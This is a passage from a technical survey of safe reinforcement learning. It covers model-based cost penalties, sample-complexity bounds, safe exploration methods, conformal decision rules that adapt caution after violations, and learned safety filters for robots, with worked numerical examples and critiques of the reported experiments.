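where n is the number of times that action a was tried in state s, and p is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. The penalty shrinks as 1/√n, the usual rate for sampling error. It grows with |S| because each next-state distribution has that many probabilities to estimate, and the logarithm allows for an unlucky sample in any of the |S||A| pairs.

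With 100 states, 4 actions, 1,000 visits to each pair and p = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.36, which is already large for costs between 0 and 1. The program also multiplies it by γβ. Without further knowledge of the system, the designers have to set β to 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible total of discounted costs. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for each step becomes about 36, so no policy can meet any limit. Reducing it to 0.01 per step would take about 13 billion visits to each pair.

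The formula is also loose. A sharper inequality for the same sampling error gives 0.20 instead of 0.36. If the designers know that each action can lead to only five neighbouring cells, they can replace |S| with 5, which lowers the penalty to about 0.08. These improvements are too small to offset a factor of 99.

A corollary extends the theorem to training. If the designers plan and collect data for K rounds and replace 4|S||A| in the logarithm with 4K|S||A|, then with probability at least 1 − p, every policy the program returns is feasible. For 30 rounds, this raises the penalty only from 0.36 to 0.41. But the corollary doesn't cover the random policy CAP uses to collect its first data, and it doesn't guarantee that the program has a solution.

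Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is so conservative that the program may have no solution. In practice they use

u(s,a) = κ/√n,

where κ is a scale that they tune. With κ = 0.2, for example, a pair visited 25 times has a penalty of 0.04 and one visited 10,000 times has a penalty of 0.002. The planner still prefers familiar states, but the size of the margin no longer comes from a proof.

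### A penalty tuned by feedback

After each round, CAP compares the cost that the policy really incurred with the limit and sets

κ ← κ + α(measured cost − limit),

where α is a small step size. If this would make κ negative, CAP sets it to zero. The margin widens after a violation and narrows when the policy stays below the limit.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on 100 random gridworlds, each with 64 cells and a 20% chance that a move goes in a random direction. The limit on the cost rate was 0.1, and training lasted 30 rounds of 500 steps. Without a penalty, an average of 10.2 policies per training run exceeded the limit. Fixed penalty scales of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 reduced this to 6.0, 2.2 and 0.7. With the tuned scale, no policy exceeded the limit in any gridworld, and the average final cost was 0.098, just under the limit.

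This result is evidence that a tuned margin much smaller than the theorem's can work. The paper presents it as validation of the theorem, but the theorem's penalty for this gridworld corresponds to κ = 8.9 even before multiplication by γβ. The count of zero is also a little puzzling, because the paper reports that CAP's first policy earned more on average than the best permitted policy, and explains that this policy may have violated the constraint. Perhaps the count leaves out that first policy.

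For larger systems, a neural network model replaces the table of counts. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the cost was the robot's speed, with a limit of 152 per episode. In Car-Racing, where the planner sees only images, any skid cost 1 and the limit was 0. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the runs below had 100 and 200 episodes:

| Scale κ | HalfCheetah: return | Final cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit | Car-Racing: return | Final cost (limit 0) | Episodes over the limit |
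|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |

On HalfCheetah, tuning set κ between 0.1, which was unsafe, and 1, which was wasteful. Two standard model-free methods, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, needed a million steps to reach returns similar to CAP's and broke the limit in about 11% and 20% of their episodes, compared with 1.7% for CAP. On Car-Racing, the tuned version drove much better than the version with κ fixed at 1, but it broke the limit in almost half of its episodes, three times as many. When the limit is zero, the measured cost can't fall below it, so the update can only raise κ.

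The tuned version no longer guarantees that any particular policy is safe, because it raises κ only after a policy has exceeded the limit, and a value that suited the last policy may be too small for the next. Under suitable conditions, such an update can keep the long-run average of the observed costs near the limit, but individual policies can still exceed it. In HalfCheetah, the penalty is the largest standard deviation that any of five networks predicts for the next state. It includes the environment's own randomness and isn't an upper bound on the model's error. The planner samples sequences of actions, and if too few meet the inflated limit, it uses those with the lowest predicted costs, so the robot may carry out a plan that doesn't meet that limit.

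### The average-cost version

CAP's theorem doesn't carry over directly to long-run averages, because β = 1/(1 − γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The Poisson identity with the true bias function h gives a replacement:

g − ĝ = μ̂(P − P̂)h ≤ span(h) × Σ μ̂(s,a)δ(s,a).

If u(s,a) is at least δ(s,a) everywhere and H is at least span(h), then

g ≤ ĝ + H × Σ μ̂(s,a)u(s,a).

The sum is the mean penalty under the model's own long-run shares, which are the unknowns ν(s,a) of the average-cost linear program. The planner can therefore solve that program with P̂ and the constraint

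Σ ν(s,a)[c(s,a) + H·u(s,a)] ≤ d,

and any policy it returns satisfies g ≤ d.

This guarantee needs a bound H on the true bias span of every policy the program might return. Long-run averages have no default bound like 1/(1 − γ), so the designers have to get H from evidence outside the log, such as the repair schedule that limited the span to 10.

The first robot's log has 300 steps from clear floor and 100 from inside a zone. Hoeffding's inequality gives penalties of 0.085 on clear floor and 0.148 inside a zone, which hold for both states with 95% confidence. This example avoids CAP's formula, which can give penalties that are slightly too small for systems with only two states. The model predicts that the robot spends 95% of its steps on clear floor and 5% inside a zone, so the mean penalty is 0.089. With H = 10, the bound on the true rate is 0.05 + 10 × 0.089 = 0.94. The planner correctly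 rejects this policy, whose true rate of 0.10 exceeds the limit of 0.06, but with so little data it would reject almost any policy.

The designers can get a tighter bound by finding the worst transition probabilities that are consistent with the log. With 3 entries in 300 steps, the probability of entering a zone is at most about 0.029. With 19 exits in 100 steps, the probability of leaving is at least about 0.118. Both limits hold together with 95% confidence, and the highest rate they allow is 0.029/(0.029 + 0.118), or about 0.20. This calculation doesn't require a separate value for H, because the minimum probability of leaving already limits the average length of a visit. If the log were also consistent with a zone the robot never leaves, the worst-case rate would be 1.

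For larger systems, the condition on single steps from the previous section can do the same job. The designers choose a function φ of the state in advance, and the planner may take an action in state s only if

c(s,a) + span(φ)·u(s,a) + Σ P̂(s′|s,a)φ(s′) ≤ d + φ(s).

The penalty is the only new term in this condition. The model's expected value for φ is off by at most span(φ)·δ(s,a), so the penalty covers the whole error. Averaging the condition over the true long-run shares of time gives g ≤ d, with no remaining error term. The designers know span(φ) because they chose φ, so they don't need to assume a bound on the true bias span.

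Suppose more data confirms the first model's estimates, 0.01 for entering a zone and 0.19 for leaving, to within 0.002. Let φ be 0 on clear floor and 5 inside a zone. On clear floor, the left side is 5 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.06, which equals d. Inside a zone, it is 1 + 5 × 0.002 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.06, which equals d + 5. The policy just passes, and 0.06 is the highest cost rate possible with errors of this size.

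The assumption about recovery is still needed, because the condition has to hold in every state the robot might reach. In a hazard state with no data, u is 1, so the penalty equals the whole span of φ and the condition fails for any choice of φ.

Saldi (2018), in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, points out that much earlier work on approximate models showed that the best value in the approximate model approaches the best value in the original, but didn't show that the policy found in the approximate model satisfies the original constraints. Saldi constructs nearly optimal policies for average-cost problems with several constraints. The construction's assumptions include minorization, a policy that satisfies every constraint with a margin, and continuous cost functions. The continuity assumption rules out violation costs.

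### The price in data

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2025) bound how much data a learner needs to find a policy that is both feasible and close to the best one in a system with S states and A actions. They assume that the learner knows the reward and cost functions and has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it queries. The learner also knows two upper bounds in advance. H bounds the bias span of both reward and cost under every deterministic policy, and B bounds the expected time any such policy takes to reach the states where it stays in the long run. They also assume a limit on how much randomness in the discounted values accumulates along a run.

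They consider two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy's reward rate may be up to ε below the best permitted one, and its cost rate may exceed the limit by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, the reward may again be ε too low, but the cost must meet the limit exactly. The strict version needs one more known number, the slack ζ: some policy must have a cost rate of at most d − ζ. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are

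relaxed: SA(B + H)/ε²

strict: SA(B + H)/(ε²ζ²).

The extra factor of 1/ζ² arises because the planner must leave a margin for estimation error. Suppose the best permitted policy has a cost rate exactly at the limit d, and the estimated cost rates may be off by η. To be sure of meeting the limit, the planner has to aim for d − η. It can choose the cautious policy, whose cost rate is d − ζ, with probability η/ζ, and the best policy otherwise. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this loses up to η/ζ in reward. To keep the loss within ε, η can be at most εζ. The number of samples needed for an accuracy of η grows as 1/η², which is 1/(ε²ζ²) when η = εζ.

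Wei and colleagues' algorithm has the same structure. It tightens the limit by εζ/32, sets a penalty weight on cost, and finds the policy with the highest reward after subtracting the penalty. It then adjusts the weight and searches again. Wei and colleagues prove that the right weight, which measures how much reward is lost per unit of tightening, is at most 3/ζ.

Costs can't be negative, so the slack ζ can't exceed the limit. With a limit of 0.06, the factor 1/ζ² is at least 278. For 100 states, 4 actions, B + H = 20 and ε = 0.01, the relaxed formula gives 80 million samples and the strict one at least 22 billion, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

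A designer can meet the limit d with the smaller number of samples by lowering the limit to d − ε and asking only for relaxed feasibility. The resulting policy's true cost rate is at most d, provided that some policy meets the lower limit. However, the policy can lose up to ε/ζ in reward in addition to the usual ε. With ε = 0.01 and ζ = 0.06, that additional loss is up to 0.17 out of a maximum of 1. The strict version uses its extra samples to avoid this loss while still meeting the limit.

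No algorithm can avoid the factor of 1/ζ² in the worst case. Wei and colleagues construct systems that differ only in the next-state distribution of a single state and action. The difference is of order εζ/H, but it determines whether a strictly feasible, nearly optimal policy must take a certain action more or less than two thirds of the time. An algorithm therefore has to detect the difference, which could be in any of the many state-action pairs, and this takes at least about SAH/(ε²ζ²) samples. A second construction gives the same bound with B in place of H, but only for algorithms that sample every pair equally often. Together, the two bounds match the number of samples their own algorithm needs, up to logarithmic factors.

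The result also shows that a total variation penalty requires more data than necessary. With a bias span of 5 and 100 states, CAP's formula requires about 32 million visits to each state-action pair to reduce the average-cost margin to 0.01. The term H/ε² is 50,000, although the constants in the proof are large. The total variation penalty covers every function of the next state, while Wei and colleagues bound errors only for the finite set of policies that their algorithm can produce.

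The guarantee is weak for safety because it limits only the average cost rate over a random choice of policy. The algorithm returns a mixture of deterministic policies, and each robot picks one at random at the start and follows it forever. If half of the robots follow a policy with a rate of 0 and the other half follow one with a rate of 0.12, the mixture meets a limit of 0.06, but the second half exceed that limit for as long as they run. Haviv's condition on individual runs would forbid this.

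### Learning under a long-term limit

A robot that learns without a simulator has only one continuing run, and its mistakes count. Aggarwal and colleagues measure performance over T steps by regret and violation. Regret is the reward the best permitted policy would have earned minus the reward actually earned. Violation is the total cost minus T times the limit, or zero if that is negative.

Their main model-based algorithm works in epochs, starting a new one when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. Each time, it computes a confidence set of transition probabilities from the data so far, then chooses a policy together with the most favourable probabilities in that set. This optimism, the opposite of CAP's approach, leads the robot to try actions that might turn out well. To compensate, the algorithm tightens the cost limit at step t by an amount proportional to √(ln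 t/t).

For ergodic systems, regret grows roughly as √T and the violation is zero. But this is soft violation, so cautious later policies can make up for unsafe early ones. The result also requires the slack to exceed

S·T_M·√(A·log T/T),

where T_M is the longest expected time to get from one state to another under any policy. With S = 100, A = 4, T_M = 100 and a slack of 0.06, this holds only from about three trillion steps onwards.

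The results are weaker under less restrictive assumptions. In a weakly communicating system, every state can be reached from every other under some policy, except for states that the robot eventually leaves for good. Particular policies may still get stuck. For these systems, Aggarwal and colleagues present a model-based algorithm whose regret and violation both grow roughly as T^(2/3), so the average excess over the limit shrinks as T^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, it falls to 0.01 after a million steps. For ergodic systems too large for a table, they give a model-free method whose regret and violation grow as T^(4/5). By the same calculation, reaching 0.01 takes ten billion steps. For weakly communicating systems, they know of no model-free method whose regret and violation grow more slowly than T.

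### Safety in every episode

A stricter goal is that every policy the robot runs while learning meets the limit. This requires the learner to know a safe policy from the start. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when the robot operates in episodes of fixed length, a learner that knows a policy strictly within the limits, and knows its costs, can with high probability avoid ever running a policy that violates the constraints. If it knows the policy but not the costs, it can estimate them cautiously and keep the same guarantee. If it knows neither, it incurs some violations while searching for such a policy, but their total doesn't grow with the number of episodes.

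ActSafe and SOOPER have the same goal in systems with continuous states. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses the data to define a set of plausible models. For each policy, it computes the highest expected cost under any of these models, as in the worst-case calculation for the first robot. The learner starts with a set of policies known to be safe. It may add a policy close to one already in the set if the known policy's worst-case cost, plus an allowance for the difference between the two, is within the limit. In the first phase, the learner ignores the task and runs whichever safe policy is expected to visit the least certain parts of the model. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies qualify. In the second phase, it maximises reward within the enlarged set.

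The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode. It also guarantees that, after enough episodes, the learner finds a policy close to the best one reachable by such safe expansion. It assumes that the dynamics and costs change gradually from state to state, that the noise is Gaussian, and that the dynamics belong to a class of smooth functions for which a Gaussian process gives valid error bars. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a function's value together with its uncertainty. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 violates the first assumption. The required number of episodes is proportional to at least the sixth power of their length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64.

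With Gaussian process models of a pendulum and a cart with a pole, ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration, while a version that planned with the average model instead of the worst plausible one did. For robots that receive only images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and didn't count violations during the first 200,000 steps, when they collected initial data. After that, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the methods they compared it with. The theorem doesn't cover this version, because nothing guarantees that the true dynamics lie within the range of the networks' predictions.

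*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, which does without the separate exploration phase. SOOPER relies on a cautious backup policy and checks each action before the robot takes it. The check adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking the action and then following the backup policy. If the total is below the limit, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. Suppose the limit for an episode is 10 and the cost so far is 6. The robot may take an action with a pessimistic future cost of 3, but not one with a pessimistic future cost of 5.

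The pessimistic prediction adds a multiple of the model's uncertainty to each step's cost, much as CAP does. For the proof, this multiple is

λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √k)·b/σ,

where C̄ is at least the largest possible cost, k is the number of state variables, b is the width of the model's error bars in standard deviations, and σ is the size of the noise. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, k = 4, b = 2 and σ = 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 about the next state then adds almost 6 to the predicted cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1. As in CAP, a provable margin is so large that the robot would rarely be allowed to leave the backup policy until the model is extremely accurate.

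Under assumptions similar to ActSafe's, Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode's expected discounted cost is within the limit with high probability. Total regret over all episodes grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the policy approaches the best permitted one. The theorem also assumes that, from every state, the backup policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best permitted policy. This includes states the backup policy would never enter by itself, such as a fast approach to an obstacle, so a controller tested only on its own routes may not meet this assumption.

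The experiments measured uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks. SOOPER stayed within the limits throughout training on five simulated tasks whose backup policies were trained under different dynamics. In five separate runs, it also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three obstacles. The car stayed within the cost limit throughout and ended with about twice the reward of its backup policy.

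ActSafe and SOOPER both assume that someone returns the robot to a starting state after each episode, and the budget starts over each time. Neither paper's theorem bounds the average cost of a robot that is never reset. Wendl and colleagues call learning from a single run without resets a challenging and crucial open problem.

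## Bounding the rate from observed outcomes

A robot that runs without resets can keep its average cost near a limit, even with a poor model, if it becomes more cautious after each violation and slightly less cautious after each step without one. The resulting bound doesn't include the one-step error δ, but it holds only if the robot observes every cost and if enough caution eventually stops the violations.

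### Adjusting caution after each loss

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give the method in a general form. At each step, the robot can choose from a family of decisions indexed by a number λ, where a low λ means a cautious decision and a high λ a bold one. It acts, observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and sets

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − ℓ(t)),

where ε is the target for the average loss, which was the limit d in earlier sections, and η is a step size. CAP's tuned penalty follows the same rule with the sign reversed.

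A learned model can supply the family of decisions. Lekeufack and colleagues suggest, among other options, choosing the action with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted loss is at most λ. For the robot among hazard zones, λ is then the highest violation probability under P̂ that the planner may accept for the next step. With ε = 0.06, a violation lowers λ by 0.94η and a clean step raises it by 0.06η, so it takes about 16 clean steps to offset one violation. If the model underestimates the danger and violations occur more often than this, λ falls until they no longer do, so the designers don't need to know how wrong the model is.

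The rule comes from conformal prediction, which turns a model's predictions into sets that contain the true outcome with a chosen frequency. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) enlarge the sets after each miss and shrink them after each success. Lekeufack and colleagues apply the idea to decisions without constructing sets.

### The telescoping proof

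If we add up the updates from step 1 to step T, all the intermediate values of λ cancel:

λ(T+1) − λ(1) = η[Tε − (ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(T))].

Rearranging gives

average loss = ε + (λ(1) − λ(T+1))/(ηT).

This holds exactly for every run, even if an adversary chooses the losses. Like Haviv's condition, it therefore limits each robot's violations, not just their expectation over robots. To get a useful bound, we only need λ to be bounded below.

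Lekeufack and colleagues assume that the decisions are "eventually safe". This means that there are a level λ_safe and a number K such that, whenever λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most ε. Then λ can never fall below λ_safe − Kη. Since λ falls by at most η per step, it would first have to spend K steps at or below λ_safe. But the average loss over those K steps is at most ε, so λ ends them no lower than it began, and it can't have reached a new low. Therefore, for T ≥ K and a starting value no lower than λ_safe − η,

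average loss ≤ ε + [(λ(1) − λ_safe)/η + K]/T.

For example, suppose that whenever λ is at or below 0, a backup routine drives the robot to clear floor and waits there. The drive takes at most 6 steps from anywhere, so λ_safe is 0. Six violating steps in 100 give an average of 0.06, so K is 100. If λ starts at 0.5 and η is 0.01, the bound is 0.06 + (50 + 100)/T.

We can do better by working out the range of λ directly. Once λ reaches zero, at most 6 more violations can follow before the robot is on clear floor, so λ never falls below −0.066. The two bounds compare as follows:

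| Steps T | Bound from the theorem | Bound from the range of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21% | 11.7% |
| 10,000 | 7.5% | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | 6.15% | 6.06% |

A larger η makes the bound approach its limit of 6% sooner. With η = 0.1, the 50 in the theorem's bound becomes 5. But a single violation then lowers λ by 0.094, so the robot alternates between aggressive and cautious driving.

### Losses the robot doesn't see

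The bound covers only recorded losses. If the robot's sensors miss a third of its violations, a recorded rate of 6% means a true rate of 9%. A hazard missing from the cost function, like the vase in Safety Gym, never affects λ.

Late observations are less of a problem. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) handles a delay of τ steps by running τ copies of the update in turn. Each copy has its own telescoping sum, so the extra term in the bound is up to τ times as large, but it still shrinks as 1/T.

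### Eventual safety in place of recurrence

The exact formula has the same form as the earlier one for the expected cost of a finite run, except that ε replaces g and λ/η replaces the bias function. Recurrence keeps the bias span finite in the model-based bounds, and eventual safety keeps λ from falling forever.

Eventual safety is less demanding in one respect, because it concerns only the cautious decisions, whereas the model-based bounds require recovery under every policy the planner might choose. But the cautious decisions have to work from any state that earlier bold decisions may have led to. Lekeufack and colleagues' definition mentions only the first K steps, but their proof applies it to any K consecutive steps. Slow recovery also weakens this bound. If a failure causes 1,000 violating steps before a repair, K has to be about 16,700, and the theorem still allows an excess of 1.7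 percentage points after a million steps.

If the damage is permanent, no K is large enough. Once the steering has failed and the robot is stuck in a zone, every later step has a cost of 1 and lowers λ by 0.94η. The exact formula still holds, but the average loss it gives approaches 0.06 + 0.94 = 1.

The update can even cause such damage. Starting from λ = 0, about 830 clean steps raise λ to 0.5. If only bold driving breaks the steering, the rule makes the robot drive more and more boldly until something fails, and the first failure may be irreversible. Designers can prevent this by putting a ceiling on λ. The upper bound on the average loss still holds, because a ceiling can only lower λ. But to choose the ceiling, they need to know in advance how boldly the robot can drive without breaking the steering, and they can't learn that from a record without failures.

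### What the average permits

Suppose the robot spends 90% of its time in an empty corridor and 10% in a crowded hall. If it never commits a violation in the corridor but commits one on 60% of its steps in the hall, its average rate is 6%, which meets the target because the violation-free steps in the corridor offset the violations in the hall.

Methods that choose one threshold in advance have the same weakness. *ReCIRC* (2026) shows that when a threshold meets the target risk on average, the risk is below the target for easy cases and above it for hard ones. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) measured this for a system that suppresses alarms in intensive care. The overall risk stayed within the 5% limit in all three repetitions. In the 6% of evaluations that lacked a usable pulse signal, however, the risk was 2.6 times as high as in those with complete signals, and it exceeded 5%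 in two of the three repetitions.

Violations can also bunch together. In the worked example, 10,000 clean steps raise λ by 6 if λ has no ceiling. If the robot then moves to a dangerous floor, it can commit about 640 violations in a row before λ returns to its value before the clean steps. If λ is capped at 1, the highest possible probability, the longest such streak is about 113. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) bounds the shortfall within any window for a similar method, but the bound is weak for short windows.

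An average can be well within its target even when the worst moments are unsafe. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a university plaza among recorded pedestrians. The target was an average distance of at least 2 m from the nearest person. With a step size of η = 50, the average distance was 3.3 m, but the robot collided with someone. With step sizes of 100 or more, it adapted faster and crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. A planner that ignored people took 8.6 seconds and collided, and one that was always cautious never arrived.

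Huriot and Sibai (2024) used the same recordings with a different controller in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*. Their loss measures how much looser the robot's collision-avoidance constraint is than it would be if the robot knew the pedestrians' true movements. In one scene they tried five loss targets, from −0.4 (strict) to 0.4 (loose), and the average loss was always within 0.014 of the target. The robot was in collision for 0, 0, 4, 0 and 18 video frames, in order from the strictest target to the loosest.

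Controlling the average very tightly makes behaviour less steady. A policy that violates the limit with probability 0.06 at every step, independently, commits 600 violations in 10,000 steps, give or take about 24. To keep the count much closer to 600, the robot has to be overcautious after an unlucky stretch and reckless after a lucky one. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove for prediction sets that no algorithm avoids this if it must keep the average within less than about 1/√T of the target. A fixed step size η keeps it within a multiple of 1/T, so the chance of a miss keeps fluctuating even when the data are steady. Shrinking the step size over time gives steadier behaviour but a looser bound on the average.

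A policy can meet the target without making sensible decisions. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) note in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that prediction sets can contain the true outcome at the right long-run frequency without using any information about the data. A robot could likewise meet the target by waiting on clear floor for 94% of its steps and sitting in a zone for the other 6%.

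*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) provides a guarantee that applies before the new policy runs. The method starts with a policy known to be safe and data on its violations. The new policy may make an action more likely than the safe policy does, but only up to a factor calibrated on that data to keep the expected loss within the limit. The constraint averages over situations whose distribution doesn't depend on the policy. This suits a system that answers separate medical questions, but a robot's actions determine which states it visits next, so the coverage problem arises again.

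### A filter that tracks its own overestimates

Two systems from 2026 combine adaptive updates with learned world models. Both are safety filters, which monitor a task policy and hand control to a backup policy when the next action looks dangerous. They detect danger with a value function trained on a learned model. This function estimates how close the robot will come to failure if the robot acts as safely as it can from now on, and a negative value means that failure looks unavoidable.

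An ordinary filter of this kind switches to the backup when the value predicted for the task policy's action is below a fixed threshold. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, which adds an allowance for error. After each step, ACoFi recomputes the value using the new observation and records how much too high the prediction was. The allowance is a quantile of these past overestimates. ACoFi moves to a higher quantile whenever an overestimate exceeds the allowance, and to a slightly lower one otherwise.

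By the telescoping argument, the overestimate exceeds the allowance on at most a chosen share α of steps in the long run. With the α = 0.2 and step size of 0.05 from the experiments, and a quantile that starts at the target level, that share is at most 21.7% after 1,000 steps. The bound needs no assumption about recovery, because after enough errors the allowance becomes infinite and no overestimate can exceed it. It would therefore hold even for a robot stuck in a hazard zone forever, so it implies little about violations. It does imply that task actions push the learned value below the safety threshold on at most a share α of steps in the long run. But the value function may be wrong, and the backup policy is not certified as safe. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft.

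They tested ACoFi on a simulated car that can only steer, with and without random disturbances, and on CarGoal, a navigation task from a successor to Safety Gym. The average numbers of unsafe steps per run were:

| Test | Steps per run | Task policy alone | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering car, as in training | about 600 | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Steering car, speed and steering disturbed | about 600 | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
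| CarGoal, α from 0.5 to 0.1 | 1,000 | 287 | 140 | 54 to 20 |

The steering car reached all its goals under every policy. In CarGoal, the task policy reached about six goals per run, while both filters reached only about one. The larger problem is that these results count a step as unsafe when the learned value is too low, so the count leaves out any hazard that the value function fails to detect.

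### A filter that tracks the world model's errors

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a case where ACoFi's error signal fails. They trained a world model on a steering car and then added a slippery region where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. When the car entered the region, ACoFi's measured overestimate stayed at zero for several steps, and the car hit an obstacle. ACoFi compares two values from the same value function, which had learned from the wrong dynamics, so the values can agree and still be wrong about the car. A filter that relies on disagreement among several networks also failed, because the networks all made the same mistake.

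Cao and Bansal's own filter measures prediction error as the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one an encoder infers from the next observation. A latent state is the model's compressed description of the scene. The adaptive update turns past errors into a radius. The filter then searches for the lowest safety value among all latent states within that radius of the next prediction, and uses it to decide whether to switch to the backup. In the slippery region the prediction error rose sharply, so the radius grew and the filter steered the car away in time.

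The radius has a ceiling because a very large radius would include states that make no physical sense. The errors then no longer stop automatically, so Cao and Bansal's theorem also assumes that a new run is exchangeable with the runs used to set the ceiling, which roughly means that it comes from the same source. Under the theorem, with the settings of their hardware test, there is at least a 75% probability that the prediction error exceeds the radius on at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the steps. Even in a long run, this bound allows the error to exceed the radius on nearly half of the steps.

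In simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under the training conditions, this filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. When Cao and Bansal delayed the observations or changed the model's time step, this filter had the highest success rate. The disagreement-based filter had fewer failures under these changes, but it often stalled the arm before it finished the task.

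An experiment replayed recorded movements in 480 runs on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to tip a tomato into a bin. With delayed observations, the best competing filter rescued half as many of the failing runs as the proposed filter. The replayed movements don't adjust after a filter intervenes, so these runs test whether the filter intervenes in time more than whether the task can continue afterwards.

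Cao and Bansal state that their filter is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. They add that the calibration runs may not include its recovery actions, which would violate the theorem's assumption. The error signal also depends partly on the model, because the encoder uses the model's prediction as well as the observation. The signal includes errors irrelevant to safety, such as a wrongly predicted wall colour, which ACoFi would ignore if it didn't affect the value function.

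### What a better model still buys

When a robot adjusts λ by its observed violations, a better model allows less caution for the same violation rate. Suppose every step offers a shortcut, and one shortcut in ten leads through a zone and causes one violation. If the model can't tell which shortcuts are harmful, a target of violations on 6% of steps limits the robot to shortcuts on 60% of steps. With a perfect model, it can take all the harmless shortcuts, on 90% of steps, without violations. But if λ has no ceiling, the update then keeps raising it until the robot also takes harmful shortcuts on 6% of steps. The robot gets faster, but its violation rate stays at 6% unless the designers lower the target.

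Lekeufack and colleagues' simulation of stock trading shows the same effect. They tested a trading program with a weakly useful forecast of returns (correlation 0.1) and a slightly misleading one (correlation −0.05). The program kept its yearly losses to the 25% limit with both forecasts, but earned high returns only with the useful one.

A better model can also tighten the bound. Huriot and Sibai calculate a safe level of λ from the largest possible errors in the predicted movements of other people. Smaller errors raise this level, so λ has less far to fall before the robot is cautious enough. If the distance from λ(1) to λ_safe in the worked example were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the theorem's bound after 10,000 steps would be 7.25% instead of 7.5%.

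## What experiments show about prediction error and violations

The bounds in earlier sections don't justify designers' usual practice of keeping whichever trained model has the lowest prediction error on held-out data. They limit the gap between the predicted and true cost rates of one policy, but each model leads the planner to a different policy. In experiments, the most accurate model has sometimes produced a poor planner, and many violations had causes other than the model's errors.

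### Two rooms and a door

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reproduces LeWorldModel, a published world model that compresses each camera image into 192 numbers and predicts how they will change. The test environment, TwoRoom, has two rooms joined by a door. The planner samples action sequences, runs them in the model and refines those that end closest to the goal, measuring distance between compressed states rather than between positions on the floor.

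Singh compared three checkpoints, or saved sets of trained weights. The original authors released one, and the other two came from the reproduction. The one-step error below is relative to a baseline that assumes nothing moves, so an error of 1 matches that baseline. The goal was a recorded position 25 or 100 frames ahead, and each success rate comes from 50 episodes.

| Checkpoint | One-step error | Goal 25 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames ahead, 150 steps allowed |
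|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early reproduction | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original release | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Corrected reproduction | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

For near goals, success rises as prediction error falls, although 50 episodes are too few to establish that the corrected checkpoint is better than either of the others. For distant goals, the least accurate checkpoint does best, leaving the agent an average of 41 units from the goal after 50 steps in an arena about 192 units across. With the other two checkpoints, the agent overshoots and ends up an average of 117 and 123 units away, farther than the 111 units that random actions leave it.

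Singh suggests that a more accurate model makes the differences between candidate plans sharper, so the planner commits to nearly maximal actions. The planner scores only the end of each plan and doesn't penalise such actions on the way. Singh didn't test this explanation, and there are others. The two overshooting checkpoints use three past frames as input and the third uses one. It also had a different learning rate and a weaker regulariser in training, and every training run used a single random seed. The experiment therefore can't tell us whether accuracy itself did the harm. It does show that one-step error was a bad guide for distant goals. (Singh writes that it would have selected the worst of the three checkpoints. By the study's own figures, it would have selected the second best.)

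The one-step error was also hard to measure. The released checkpoint has an error of 0.410 when images are given the colour scaling used in training, and 5.1 when they aren't. In the corrected checkpoint, the stored averages that one layer uses to rescale signals were out of date, which raised the validation loss about 300-fold, from 0.015 to 4.6. Singh fixed the averages without changing any weights. On a checkpoint that didn't need the fix, the same procedure changed the loss by less than 2% but reversed the outcome of 7 of the 50 planning episodes.

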